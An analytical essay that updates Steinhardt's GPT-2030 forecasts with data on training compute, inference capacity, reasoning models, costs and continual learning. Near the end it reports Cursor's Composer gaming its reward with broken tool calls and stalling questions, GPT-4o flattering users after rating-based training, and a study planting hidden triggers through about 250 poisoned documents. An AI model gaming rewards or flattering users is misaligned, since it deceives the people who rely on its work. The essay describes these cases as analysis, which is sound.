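The assumption of 10²⁸ FLOP now looks low. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is the one for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies rarely publish such figures, so larger runs have probably happened since. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed from Anthropic's chip supply that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, took around 10²⁷ FLOP.

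Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computation used to train frontier models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If growth continued at that rate from Grok 4, training runs would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in the spring of 2027, three years earlier than projected. Growth would have to slow to about 1.8 times a year for them to reach that level only in mid-2030.

Growth in training computation may well slow, though probably not that much. About a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI warns that the trend could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Companies also sometimes choose smaller runs, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. And the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, so training runs cannot keep growing at twice that rate without taking an ever larger share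 of the supply. But even if runs grew only 2.5 times a year, one would reach 10²⁸ operations before the end of 2028.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the training computation of the largest when it was written. Starting from Grok 4, that comes to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 50 times Steinhardt's figure. Chip production should allow this. Epoch AI estimated in an earlier study that manufacturers could supply enough chips by 2030 for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The bottom of that range is ten times Steinhardt's figure.

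With 50 times the computation, the square-root rule gives an overhang of about 13 million human-years, above the 10 million that Steinhardt set as his 75th percentile. Training would also take about 1,100 trillion tokens, more text than Epoch AI expects the whole indexed web to hold by then. So his worry about data may have been right but a few years early. *AI in 2030* expects synthetic data, along with other data such as images and video, to fill the gap.

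Other forecasters of the time expected more copies than Steinhardt did. According to Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky used Ajeya Cotra's forecast in 2022 to estimate that the computation needed to train a human-level system, assumed to be 10³⁰ FLOP, could run 100 million copies for a year each. Steinhardt thought this a bit high, because his own method would give 18 million for a training run of that size. He said that Cotra and Tom Davidson had also arrived at larger numbers, and guessed that the main reason was how he modelled the shortage of text. By the 3D rule, 100 million human-years would require about 13 times the text on today's web. The higher figure therefore depends heavily on finding other kinds of data, though this isn't an error in Cotra's forecast, which was based on the computation in a human brain and not on the supply of text.

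### What the world's chips can run

The overhang measures how much work a training budget could support. A more direct approach is to count existing chips and calculate how fast they could generate text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) does this for Nvidia's two main Blackwell systems, the GB200 and GB300. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that all of them serve Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

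Theoretical limits alone would overstate the chips' speed, so the authors fitted their calculation to 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5. In practice the chips reached about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth. This lowered the estimate for one rack of 72 GB200 chips from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

The table adds the number of human-speed copies, at 8.3 tokens a second each.

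| Input and output per request (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Human-speed copies |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 720 million |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million | 60 million |

The first row describes ordinary chat and search, and the last describes a coding agent working on a large program. The number of copies that can run at once falls by a factor of 40 between them. A factor of 16 comes from the input, which the model has to process before it can write anything, because the last row has 16 times as much input for the same output. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from attention, which takes more arithmetic per token as the context gets longer. The chips must also store and read intermediate results for every user, called the KV cache, which grows with the context too. A rack reaches full efficiency with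 about 870 users at 8,000 tokens, but at 25,000 tokens, 130 users are enough to keep its arithmetic fully busy.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, August 2026) reported that long, many-step agent sessions now dominate the traffic on commercial systems. This points toward the bottom of the table, but 60 million is probably too low. Epoch AI treated every request as new, whereas an agent's context stays mostly the same from one step to the next, so the system can keep the KV cache instead of rebuilding it. In the coding sessions that *AgentX* used for its benchmark, more than 95% of the input was already in the cache.

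These are also copies of a mid-sized model. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well as GPT-5 did in August 2025. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. If half of that price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses, serving GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much. GPT-2030 would be far more expensive to serve because, by Steinhardt's median estimate, it needs about 250 times as much computation per token as Kimi K2.6.

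OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including for research and training. If all of that had gone to serving Kimi K2.6, it would have run between 15 million and 900 million human-speed copies, depending on context length. GPT-2030 would need 250 times as much computing power per copy, which reduces the range to between 60,000 and 3.6 million. Steinhardt projected that GPT-2030's owner would be able to run 1.5 million copies in 2030. OpenAI had enough computing power for that four and a half years early, but only with fairly short contexts.

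### Supply against demand

Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would grow about 250-fold between the end of 2025 and mid-2030, just enough to offset the extra compute each copy of GPT-2030 would need. The world could then run as many copies of GPT-2030 as it could of Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025.

The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But new chips have improved more at running models than their arithmetic speed suggests. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate from May showed almost no difference in growth between short and long requests,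 so it was probably too low for agents.

Demand is growing faster than any of these rates. The number of tokens processed has been rising about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. Google reported 1.2 billion tokens a second, probably counting input as well as output. If one token in nine is output, as Epoch AI assumes, Google's models already write text at the combined thinking speed of 16 million people. This is ten times the number of copies Steinhardt expected one company to run in 2030, but many of those tokens are used for search summaries, which do not need the best model.

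If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand roughly triples relative to supply every year. If supply grows 4.6-fold, as Li measured, demand still roughly doubles relative to supply. Demand can't outgrow supply like this for long, because people can't use more tokens than chips produce. Prices for large models would rise, and ordinary users would move to smaller ones. Some of the growth in demand also reflects falling prices and may not represent demand for large models. Even so, a company that could run a million copies for its own research would have to take those chips from paying customers.

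### What additional copies contribute

A million copies do a million times the work of one only if the work splits into a million separate pieces. The simplest way to use many copies is to have all of them attempt the same problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on a set of real software bugs. A single attempt per bug fixed 15.9% of them, while 250 attempts per bug produced at least one correct fix for 56%. Solving three and a half times as many problems therefore took 250 times as much output. It also relied on tests that picked out the correct fix. Where no such check existed and the answer had to be chosen by a vote among the copies, results stopped improving after about 100 attempts.

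Teams of agents that divide up a task have given mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, giving each the same token budget. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions separately, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents working independently amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold under a coordinator. Once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, adding more agents tended to help little or make results worse. That threshold comes from 2025 models and may not hold for later ones.

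Larger gains often come with greater token use. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90% on its internal research tests. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and on a related test of web research, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent allowed the same number of tokens might have closed much of the gap.

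The benefit of running more copies can disappear quickly, as an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 showed. Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. While hundreds of tests were failing, each copy could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, their next task, was effectively a single huge test. All 16 copies ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work, so they were no more useful than one. Carlini got them working in parallel again by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each copy had its own part of the kernel to debug.

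Much larger teams can succeed, as OpenAI's team of about 10,000 agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. But one successful run doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents contributed.

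## How reasoning models changed the assumptions

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt counted a model's work in tokens, which assumes that a token is worth about as much in one model as in another. He knew this assumption was crude. He also expected models to improve mainly through larger training runs on more data. He based his projections on the models of 2023, whose chains of thought (the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering) got stuck after a few thousand tokens.

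These assumptions were reasonable at the time. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely used models trained to reason at length, and each of the assumptions has since needed correcting. Steinhardt anticipated part of this, listing better chains of thought among the easy improvements still available in mathematics. But he did not work out how long chains would affect his estimates of how fast models would run and how many copies could run at once.

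### Training on answers that can be checked

Developers make a reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to a model already trained to predict text. They collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Nobody has to write out solutions or grade the intermediate steps.

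The Chinese company DeepSeek published its version of this method in January 2025, along with the weights of its reasoning model R1. The method, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If r is an attempt's reward, its weight in the training update is

(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the update strongly favors the few successes. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The developer therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

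Because the reward depends on the final answer, the training favors any habit that leads to correct answers more often. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the models learn to break a complex task into parts, recognize their own mistakes and change strategy before they answer. This is probably why their chains of thought can run so much longer than those of 2023 models, since a model that cannot recover from a mistake gains little from writing more.

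### Accuracy and inference-time compute

OpenAI announced o1 with a chart of its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. With 100 times as much computation per answer, accuracy rose from around 20% to around 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The points lay near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold increase in computation added about 30 percentage points and every doubling about 9. If c is the computation as a multiple of the starting amount, then

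accuracy ≈ 20% + 30% × log₁₀(c).

The line has to flatten eventually, because it would pass 100% at about 460 times the starting amount. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis, so outsiders know the ratio but not how many tokens the model used.

Reasoning can substitute for a larger training run. MIRI reports that on three science and mathematics benchmarks, a model of similar scale without reasoning would need 10 times the training computation to match a reasoning model. Epoch AI has measured fivefold annual growth in training computation, and at that rate developers would otherwise have waited about 17 months for a run that size.

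Language models can now improve greatly without larger training runs. GPT-5, a reasoning model released less than six months after GPT-4.5, was much better despite its smaller training run. The models of 2026 already prove theorems as well as Steinhardt expected of a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, though the largest training runs with public estimates used about a tenth as much compute.

Some tasks remain too hard for a model however many tokens it writes, and further reinforcement learning can enable the model to do them. But Epoch AI agrees with critics that this happens largely because the training teaches the model to use longer output well. Harder tasks often need more steps, and the training does not seem to increase the number of steps a model can carry out in a single forward pass.

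### What longer answers do to the number of copies

Steinhardt's 1.5 million human-speed copies would write 750 million tokens a minute. If a task takes 2,000 tokens, they finish 375,000 tasks a minute. If it takes 50 times as many tokens, or 100,000, they finish only 7,500, even though their output measured in human-years is the same. The true number would be lower still, because chips produce fewer tokens per second when the text is long.

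Whether this is a loss depends on the tasks. Going by the o1 chart, using 50 times as many tokens would raise accuracy from 20% to about 71%. Short answers would give 75,000 correct results a minute, and long ones about 5,300. An owner who wants as many correct results as possible, and can check them easily, would do better with short answers. But an accuracy of 20% may mean that the model always solves one problem in five and never solves the rest. Short answers would then be useless for the remaining problems, which include the ones that matter most for research.

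Steinhardt's Appendix B did allow for models that write their own training material, generating 32 chains of thought for every five they learn from. Each useful chain takes 6.4 forward passes to produce and two more to learn from, for a total of 8.4, compared with three in ordinary training. By his square-root rule, this 2.8-fold increase enlarges the training overhang by a further factor of 1.7, which raises his estimate from 180-fold growth to 300-fold.

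This is close to what reinforcement learning does, but he counted the extra computation only in training, where it makes the overhang larger. He did not consider that the finished model would also write long chains of thought for every user, which reduces the number of tasks the same chips can handle. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the two uses "inference-during-training" and "inference-at-deployment". Developers now do both, so the 2023 estimate of copies is too low given the extra computation in training, but too high given the computation each task now uses.

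### Whether progress sped up

The best evidence that reasoning models changed the pace of progress comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI took every model that set a record on release and fitted separate straight lines to those with and without reasoning. The line for the 10 models without reasoning rises 6 points a year, and the line for the 13 reasoning models rises 14.

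The second line also starts nearly 5 points higher in September 2024. If the older trend had continued, the best model of June 2026 would have scored about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162, which would have taken almost three more years to reach at the old pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier data and measuring how well it predicted later results. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best on three of four measures: the index, the length of task that models can complete, and a combined score on mathematics benchmarks. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data show a speed-up more clearly than its size or shape.

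The fourth measure did not speed up at all. It was WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The measures that did speed up lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, and progress may have been slower elsewhere. (WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.)

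It is also unclear how much of the speed-up comes from reasoning itself. Developers began spending more on reinforcement learning and inference at about the same time, and Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Pairs of closely related models allow a more direct comparison.

| Less computation per answer | Score | More computation per answer | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
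| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 143.6 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 158.7 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 158.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so most of the 6.6-point gap between them must come from the added training and the reasoning it made possible. A gain that size would have taken about a year at the old rate, but R1 came out less than a month after V3. Alibaba's two Qwen models differ by nearly as much. The gap between GPT-5.5 and its quick-answer version is even larger, though those two may differ in other ways.

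OpenAI's Pro versions, which use extra computation on each answer, gain much less over models that already reason. They set five of the 13 records, so the upper line partly reflects the use of more computation per question. But a gain of 3 points is less than three months of progress at the new rate, so better training must account for most of the rise since 2025.

The trend may have weakened slightly in the summer of 2026. No model released between early June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, while the trend line rose by 2.5 points, a difference well within the normal scatter. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the organization tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November, none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for employees.

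### Ord's argument about cost

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that progress of this kind is expensive in a new way. A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for long answers every time someone asks a question. If reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer answers worthwhile, each gain in ability raises the cost of using the model.

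He also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on the computation that goes into it. A second panel of OpenAI's chart showed that 100 times as much of this training raised o1's accuracy from about 33% to about 66%, which is roughly half the slope for inference. Matching a gain that took 100 times the inference would therefore take about 10,000 times the training. (Using the figures as read off the chart, without rounding the slope to a half, gives closer to 4,000.)

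Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that if the model needs 100 times the computation per task, its owner can apply it to only 1% as many tasks on the day it is ready. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, from January 2025, draws the same conclusion about Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies. The most expensive setting of OpenAI's o3 then cost about $3,000 a task, so a million tasks would have cost $3 billion.

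Large tasks are expensive for people too, which is one difficulty with Ord's argument. Suppose a model does a job for $5 that a person would do for $100, and its successor does a job for $200 that a person would do for $4,000. The cost per task has risen 40-fold, but both models cost 5% as much as a person. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of the human cost. By that definition, some of the growth in spending comes only from models doing bigger jobs.

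### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that high costs do not last. Its example was FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of three, equivalent to a factor of five per year. Epoch AI also doubted the 10,000-fold figure because it rests on a few points from one early chart, and because a better training algorithm had more than doubled the slope in a smaller experiment.

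Its later estimate is higher. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks, and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. The cost fell fastest, at 75-fold a year, when a score had just been reached, and the rate slowed to about fivefold two years after that. In their leading example, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents. That is a fall of nearly 100-fold a year, which is an extreme case.

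Other ways of measuring give slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a five- to tenfold fall each year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected posted prices for more than 3,000 models and found that, adjusted for quality, they only about halved each year. Zhu's index follows prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score, which probably explains much of the difference. Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the annual rate by two thirds.

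Even so, users don't necessarily pay less for a finished task. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the total cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen, because people keep testing better models that reason for longer. Ord and Epoch AI are both right, Ord about the newest models and Epoch AI about the cost of the same ability a year or two later.

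Price is an imperfect measure of how many copies a developer can run, because prices also fall when companies accept smaller profits. A developer can run more copies of its own model when the model needs less computation or when it buys better chips. To isolate the reduction in computation, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, where competition keeps profits low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They found about a threefold improvement a year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would need three and a half years to make up for a 50-fold increase in tokens per task. At 13-fold a year, it would need 18 months.

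### Fewer tokens per task

The newest models have begun to use fewer tokens. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, when both had the same score on its main index. At the highest effort setting, Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and Fable wrote 78,000. At the human rate, that is 54 minutes of thought for Astra and 2.6 hours for Fable. Both token counts are far above the few thousand at which the models of 2023 got stuck, though many of the tasks involve several steps rather than one unbroken chain. A human-year of output is enough for about 9,700 tasks from Astra but 3,400 from Fable, so the same number of human-years can mean nearly three times as much work.

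On coding tasks, Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a third of the tokens. But OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra, and the cost per coding task rose by about 15%. If the higher price reflects a larger model, OpenAI has moved some of the computation back from long chains of thought into each forward pass, and the reduction in tokens would overstate the reduction in the chips needed.

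Taking fewer turns may also have made some of the work worse. On a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and received a lower rating.

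## Whether copies learn together from experience

People pass on what they learn by explaining it, which is slow and loses a good deal. Copies of a language model could avoid this. They have the same weights, so an adjustment that improves one copy also improves the rest. Their owner can combine the adjustments from many copies and load the result onto all of them. Steinhardt credits this argument to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. If a million copies each work for a day, the model gains about 2,700 years of experience, which Steinhardt rounded to 2,500. He put the figure for GPT-4 at 125 years a day. He thought shared learning might be one of models' most important advantages, because it would let them quickly pick up any skill they lacked.

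### Where the million learners come from

Steinhardt estimated the number of learners separately from hardware and from users. The hardware estimate is 1.5 million, the number of human-speed copies that the owner's chips could run. But learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as writing one, so the same chips could support only about 500,000 copies that learn from everything they write. This threefold difference is small compared with the 25-fold range he gave for the training overhang.

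GPT-2030 would process its training text, about 160 trillion tokens in 1.2 years, at the same rate as half a million human-speed copies. The two figures match because ordinary training is already a kind of shared learning, in which many chips process different pieces of text at once and pool the results. Hinton's argument extends this from text people have already written to experience the copies gather themselves.

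Steinhardt based the user estimate on ChatGPT's 13 million daily users in January 2023. He assumed that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, or about 50,000 person-days of text a day in total. A future assistant with 20 times the audience, or about 250 million daily users, would then produce a million person-days of text a day, which is five and a half minutes, or roughly 2,800 tokens, per user.

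### Averaging the updates

For each training example, a computer calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the effect of a small change in that weight on the model's error. A single gradient is a poor guide, because part of it reflects the oddities of that one example. Averaging over a batch of B examples cancels much of this noise:

average gradient = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B.

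The variance of the average gradient falls in proportion to 1/B, where B is the number of gradients averaged. The average is the same whether one machine calculates all the gradients or a million machines calculate one each.

How large a batch can usefully get depends on how noisy the gradients are. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, defined a gradient noise scale, which is roughly the variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If B_noise is the noise scale, one update improves the model by

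maximum improvement / (1 + B_noise / B).

If the noise scale is 1 million examples, a batch of 100,000 gets 9% of the maximum improvement per update, a batch of 1 million gets 50%, and a batch of 10 million gets 91%. The first tenfold increase makes each update 5.5 times as useful, but the second makes it less than twice as useful. The batch size where returns begin to level off, here 1 million, is called the critical batch size. Training at that size takes twice the minimum amount of data and twice the minimum number of updates.

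McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from 20 for a network that compresses pictures of house numbers to more than 10 million for agents that play the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted these sizes to within about a factor of ten. Both the critical batch size and the noise scale tend to be larger for harder tasks, and they typically grow tenfold or more during training as the model improves. This helps Steinhardt's case, since GPT-2030 would be a strong model learning hard tasks.

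He cited this result, and the routine use of batches in the millions, as evidence that a million copies could learn in parallel with little waste. But developers measure language model batches in tokens, and a million copies running at human speed write 8.3 million tokens a second. If the critical batch size were 10 million tokens, the owner would have to update every copy every 1.2 seconds to stay within it. The owner could also collect an hour of experience and train on it in 3,000 successive batches, but the copies would then be acting on slightly old weights. Averaging the whole hour into one update would waste nearly all of it, because by the formula that update would improve the model only twice as much as a single batch of 10 million tokens.

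The result also assumes that every example comes with a measure of how wrong the model was, and that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. It doesn't address whether improvement on the training examples carries over to new situations. Conversations fit these assumptions poorly, because they have no answer key and because millions of users ask about the same thing on the day of a big news event. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) drops the strong assumptions behind the noise scale and measures the critical batch size of language models more directly, with short stretches of extra training. This gives a better number for text, where the next word always serves as the right answer, but it doesn't show what a model could learn from a conversation in which the user's only feedback is "thanks".

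### The users arrived early

ChatGPT passed 250 million daily users more than four years before 2030. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) puts its mobile app at 392 million daily users in December 2025, compared with just over 60 million for Google's Gemini and about 2.5 million for Claude. These figures exclude website users.

Growth was less steady in 2026. ChatGPT's app lost daily users worldwide for three months in a row early in the year, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), and the firm's September brief reported that growth across all chatbot apps had slowed every month. Still, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users at the end of August, up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. Even if only a quarter of them used it on a given day,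 that would be 250 million daily users. Gemini had 750 million monthly users in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). About 17% of its app's monthly users use the app on a given day. If the share is the same outside the app, Gemini has about 130 million daily users, half of what Steinhardt assumed.

The amount of text matters more than the number of people. A million person-days of text is 720 billion tokens, and ChatGPT was probably writing that much each day by the summer of 2025. Its users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day in August 2025, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025), so its answers needed to average only 240 tokens, or 180 words, which is an ordinary length. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time.

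However, models seem to learn far less from each token than people do. At the human rate, Qwen3's training text comes to 137,000 years of thought, yet Qwen3 still could not do many jobs that people learn in weeks. "2,500 human-equivalent years of learning" a day is therefore best read as a measure of how much material goes in. Most of ChatGPT's text is also its own writing, so it could learn mainly from users' reactions, which are much shorter.

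### What assistants do instead

As far as the companies disclose, none of the leading assistants of 2026 updates its weights continually; developers retrain them periodically instead. Cursor, a code editor company that does not follow the usual practice, describes that practice as training on fixed datasets or the work of paid labelers, then releasing a new named model every few months. The intervals have become short, and OpenAI's flagship, for example, was GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

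Under their 2025 policies, OpenAI and Anthropic could train on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, but they excluded business customers' data by default. So copies do learn together from experience to some extent, but with a delay of months and after people have filtered and selected the data.

Between releases, assistants rely on notes. ChatGPT has been able to store facts about its users since 2024, and since April 2025 it has also drawn on their past conversations. Coding agents such as Claude Code read a file of project instructions at the start of a session and can add to it. The software puts these notes into the model's context, the text available to it while it works, without changing its weights. People can read, correct or delete the notes, and a company can share learning on a small scale by giving all of its agents the same file.

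The drawback is that contexts are too small. A context of a million tokens holds about 33 hours of thought at the human rate, or four working days, and a million copies would fill 720,000 such contexts a day. A person or a model therefore has to select what will matter later and summarize it. Written summaries suit facts and rules better than skills; a new employee still can't negotiate very well after reading excellent notes on how to do it.

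### Learning from live use

Cursor comes closest to the shared learning Steinhardt described. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and Cursor uses reinforcement learning to train it on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a model, collecting data on it and training the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours, according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*.

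The training rewards the model for showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above a chosen threshold. For example, let an accepted suggestion earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%.

Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain seems to have come from withholding bad suggestions. This helps programmers concentrate, but it is a modest improvement to learn from hundreds of millions of interactions a day.

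In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Daily Dose of DS, a data science publication, divides the loop into five stages: collect billions of tokens from users' sessions, turn them into rewards, update the weights, test the new version for regressions, and release it. A reward might depend on whether the user kept an edit or sent an annoyed follow-up. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. It prefers live sessions to simulated ones because it can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but can't simulate the programmer's behavior as accurately.

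The gains were real but small. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. A billion tokens is nearly four human-years, so each cycle draws on at least seven or eight years' worth of text. A programmer with that much more experience would hope to improve by more than 2%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Composer had already been heavily trained and the easy lessons were gone. Still, it suggests that a model can train on a lot of experience and improve only slightly.

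Composer is also built only partly from live experience. Its 2.5 version starts from the open model Kimi K2.5, and Cursor, the company with the fastest updates, still expects its next big improvement to come from a conventional training run. It is training a much larger successor from scratch with ten times the total computation.

### Why continual learning is hard

The clearest difficulty in these products is weak feedback. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work, by making broken tool calls and by asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. GitHub had a related problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a heavy focus on acceptance rates can favor many short, simple suggestions, so the company began to count how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code. Feedback is even worse outside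 programming, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update trained partly on users' ratings made GPT-4o flatter them.

Longer tasks make it harder to tell which step caused the result. Cursor notes that one attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the only feedback is that the user deleted the result, there is little information to train on.

Forgetting is an older problem. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training on new material can overwrite earlier learning. Developers of language models avoid this by mixing old and new data, which is affordable every few months but expensive every few hours. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examined the same problem on a smaller scale, in models at Bosch that predict when machines need maintenance. The study covered five years and 25 product configurations. Each new configuration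 brought new data, and it was often not feasible to keep all the old sensor records. Methods designed to limit forgetting cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning (further training on the new data). This is encouraging for language models, but a maintenance model has one narrow task, and its predictions can eventually be checked against whether the machine broke down.

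A model that learns from the public also learns from people who want to corrupt it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The trigger mostly made the models produce gibberish, and a harmful one may be harder to plant. But if a similar number is enough in practice, having more users would give little protection, because an attacker would need a fixed number of conversations rather than a fixed share.

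Privacy limits what a company can train a model on, and the most instructive conversations are often not the safest to use. A model trained on one client's documents might reproduce them for another, and a fact is harder to delete from the model's weights than from a file of notes.

Every update also creates a new model, which may have new faults. Cursor can run its coding tests within a five-hour cycle. Developers of general assistants also test for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, which can take days or weeks. If they updated their models continually, they would have to repeat these tests after each update or trust that nothing important had changed.

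Updating the model separately for each user would avoid some of these risks, but copies would not learn from each other's experience. It would also raise costs, because chips could no longer process different users' requests in the same batch.

### Research on the problem

Researchers have made progress on forgetting. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a model a large table of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. When the model learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that this fact uses much more than other text does. After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning that taught it about as much.

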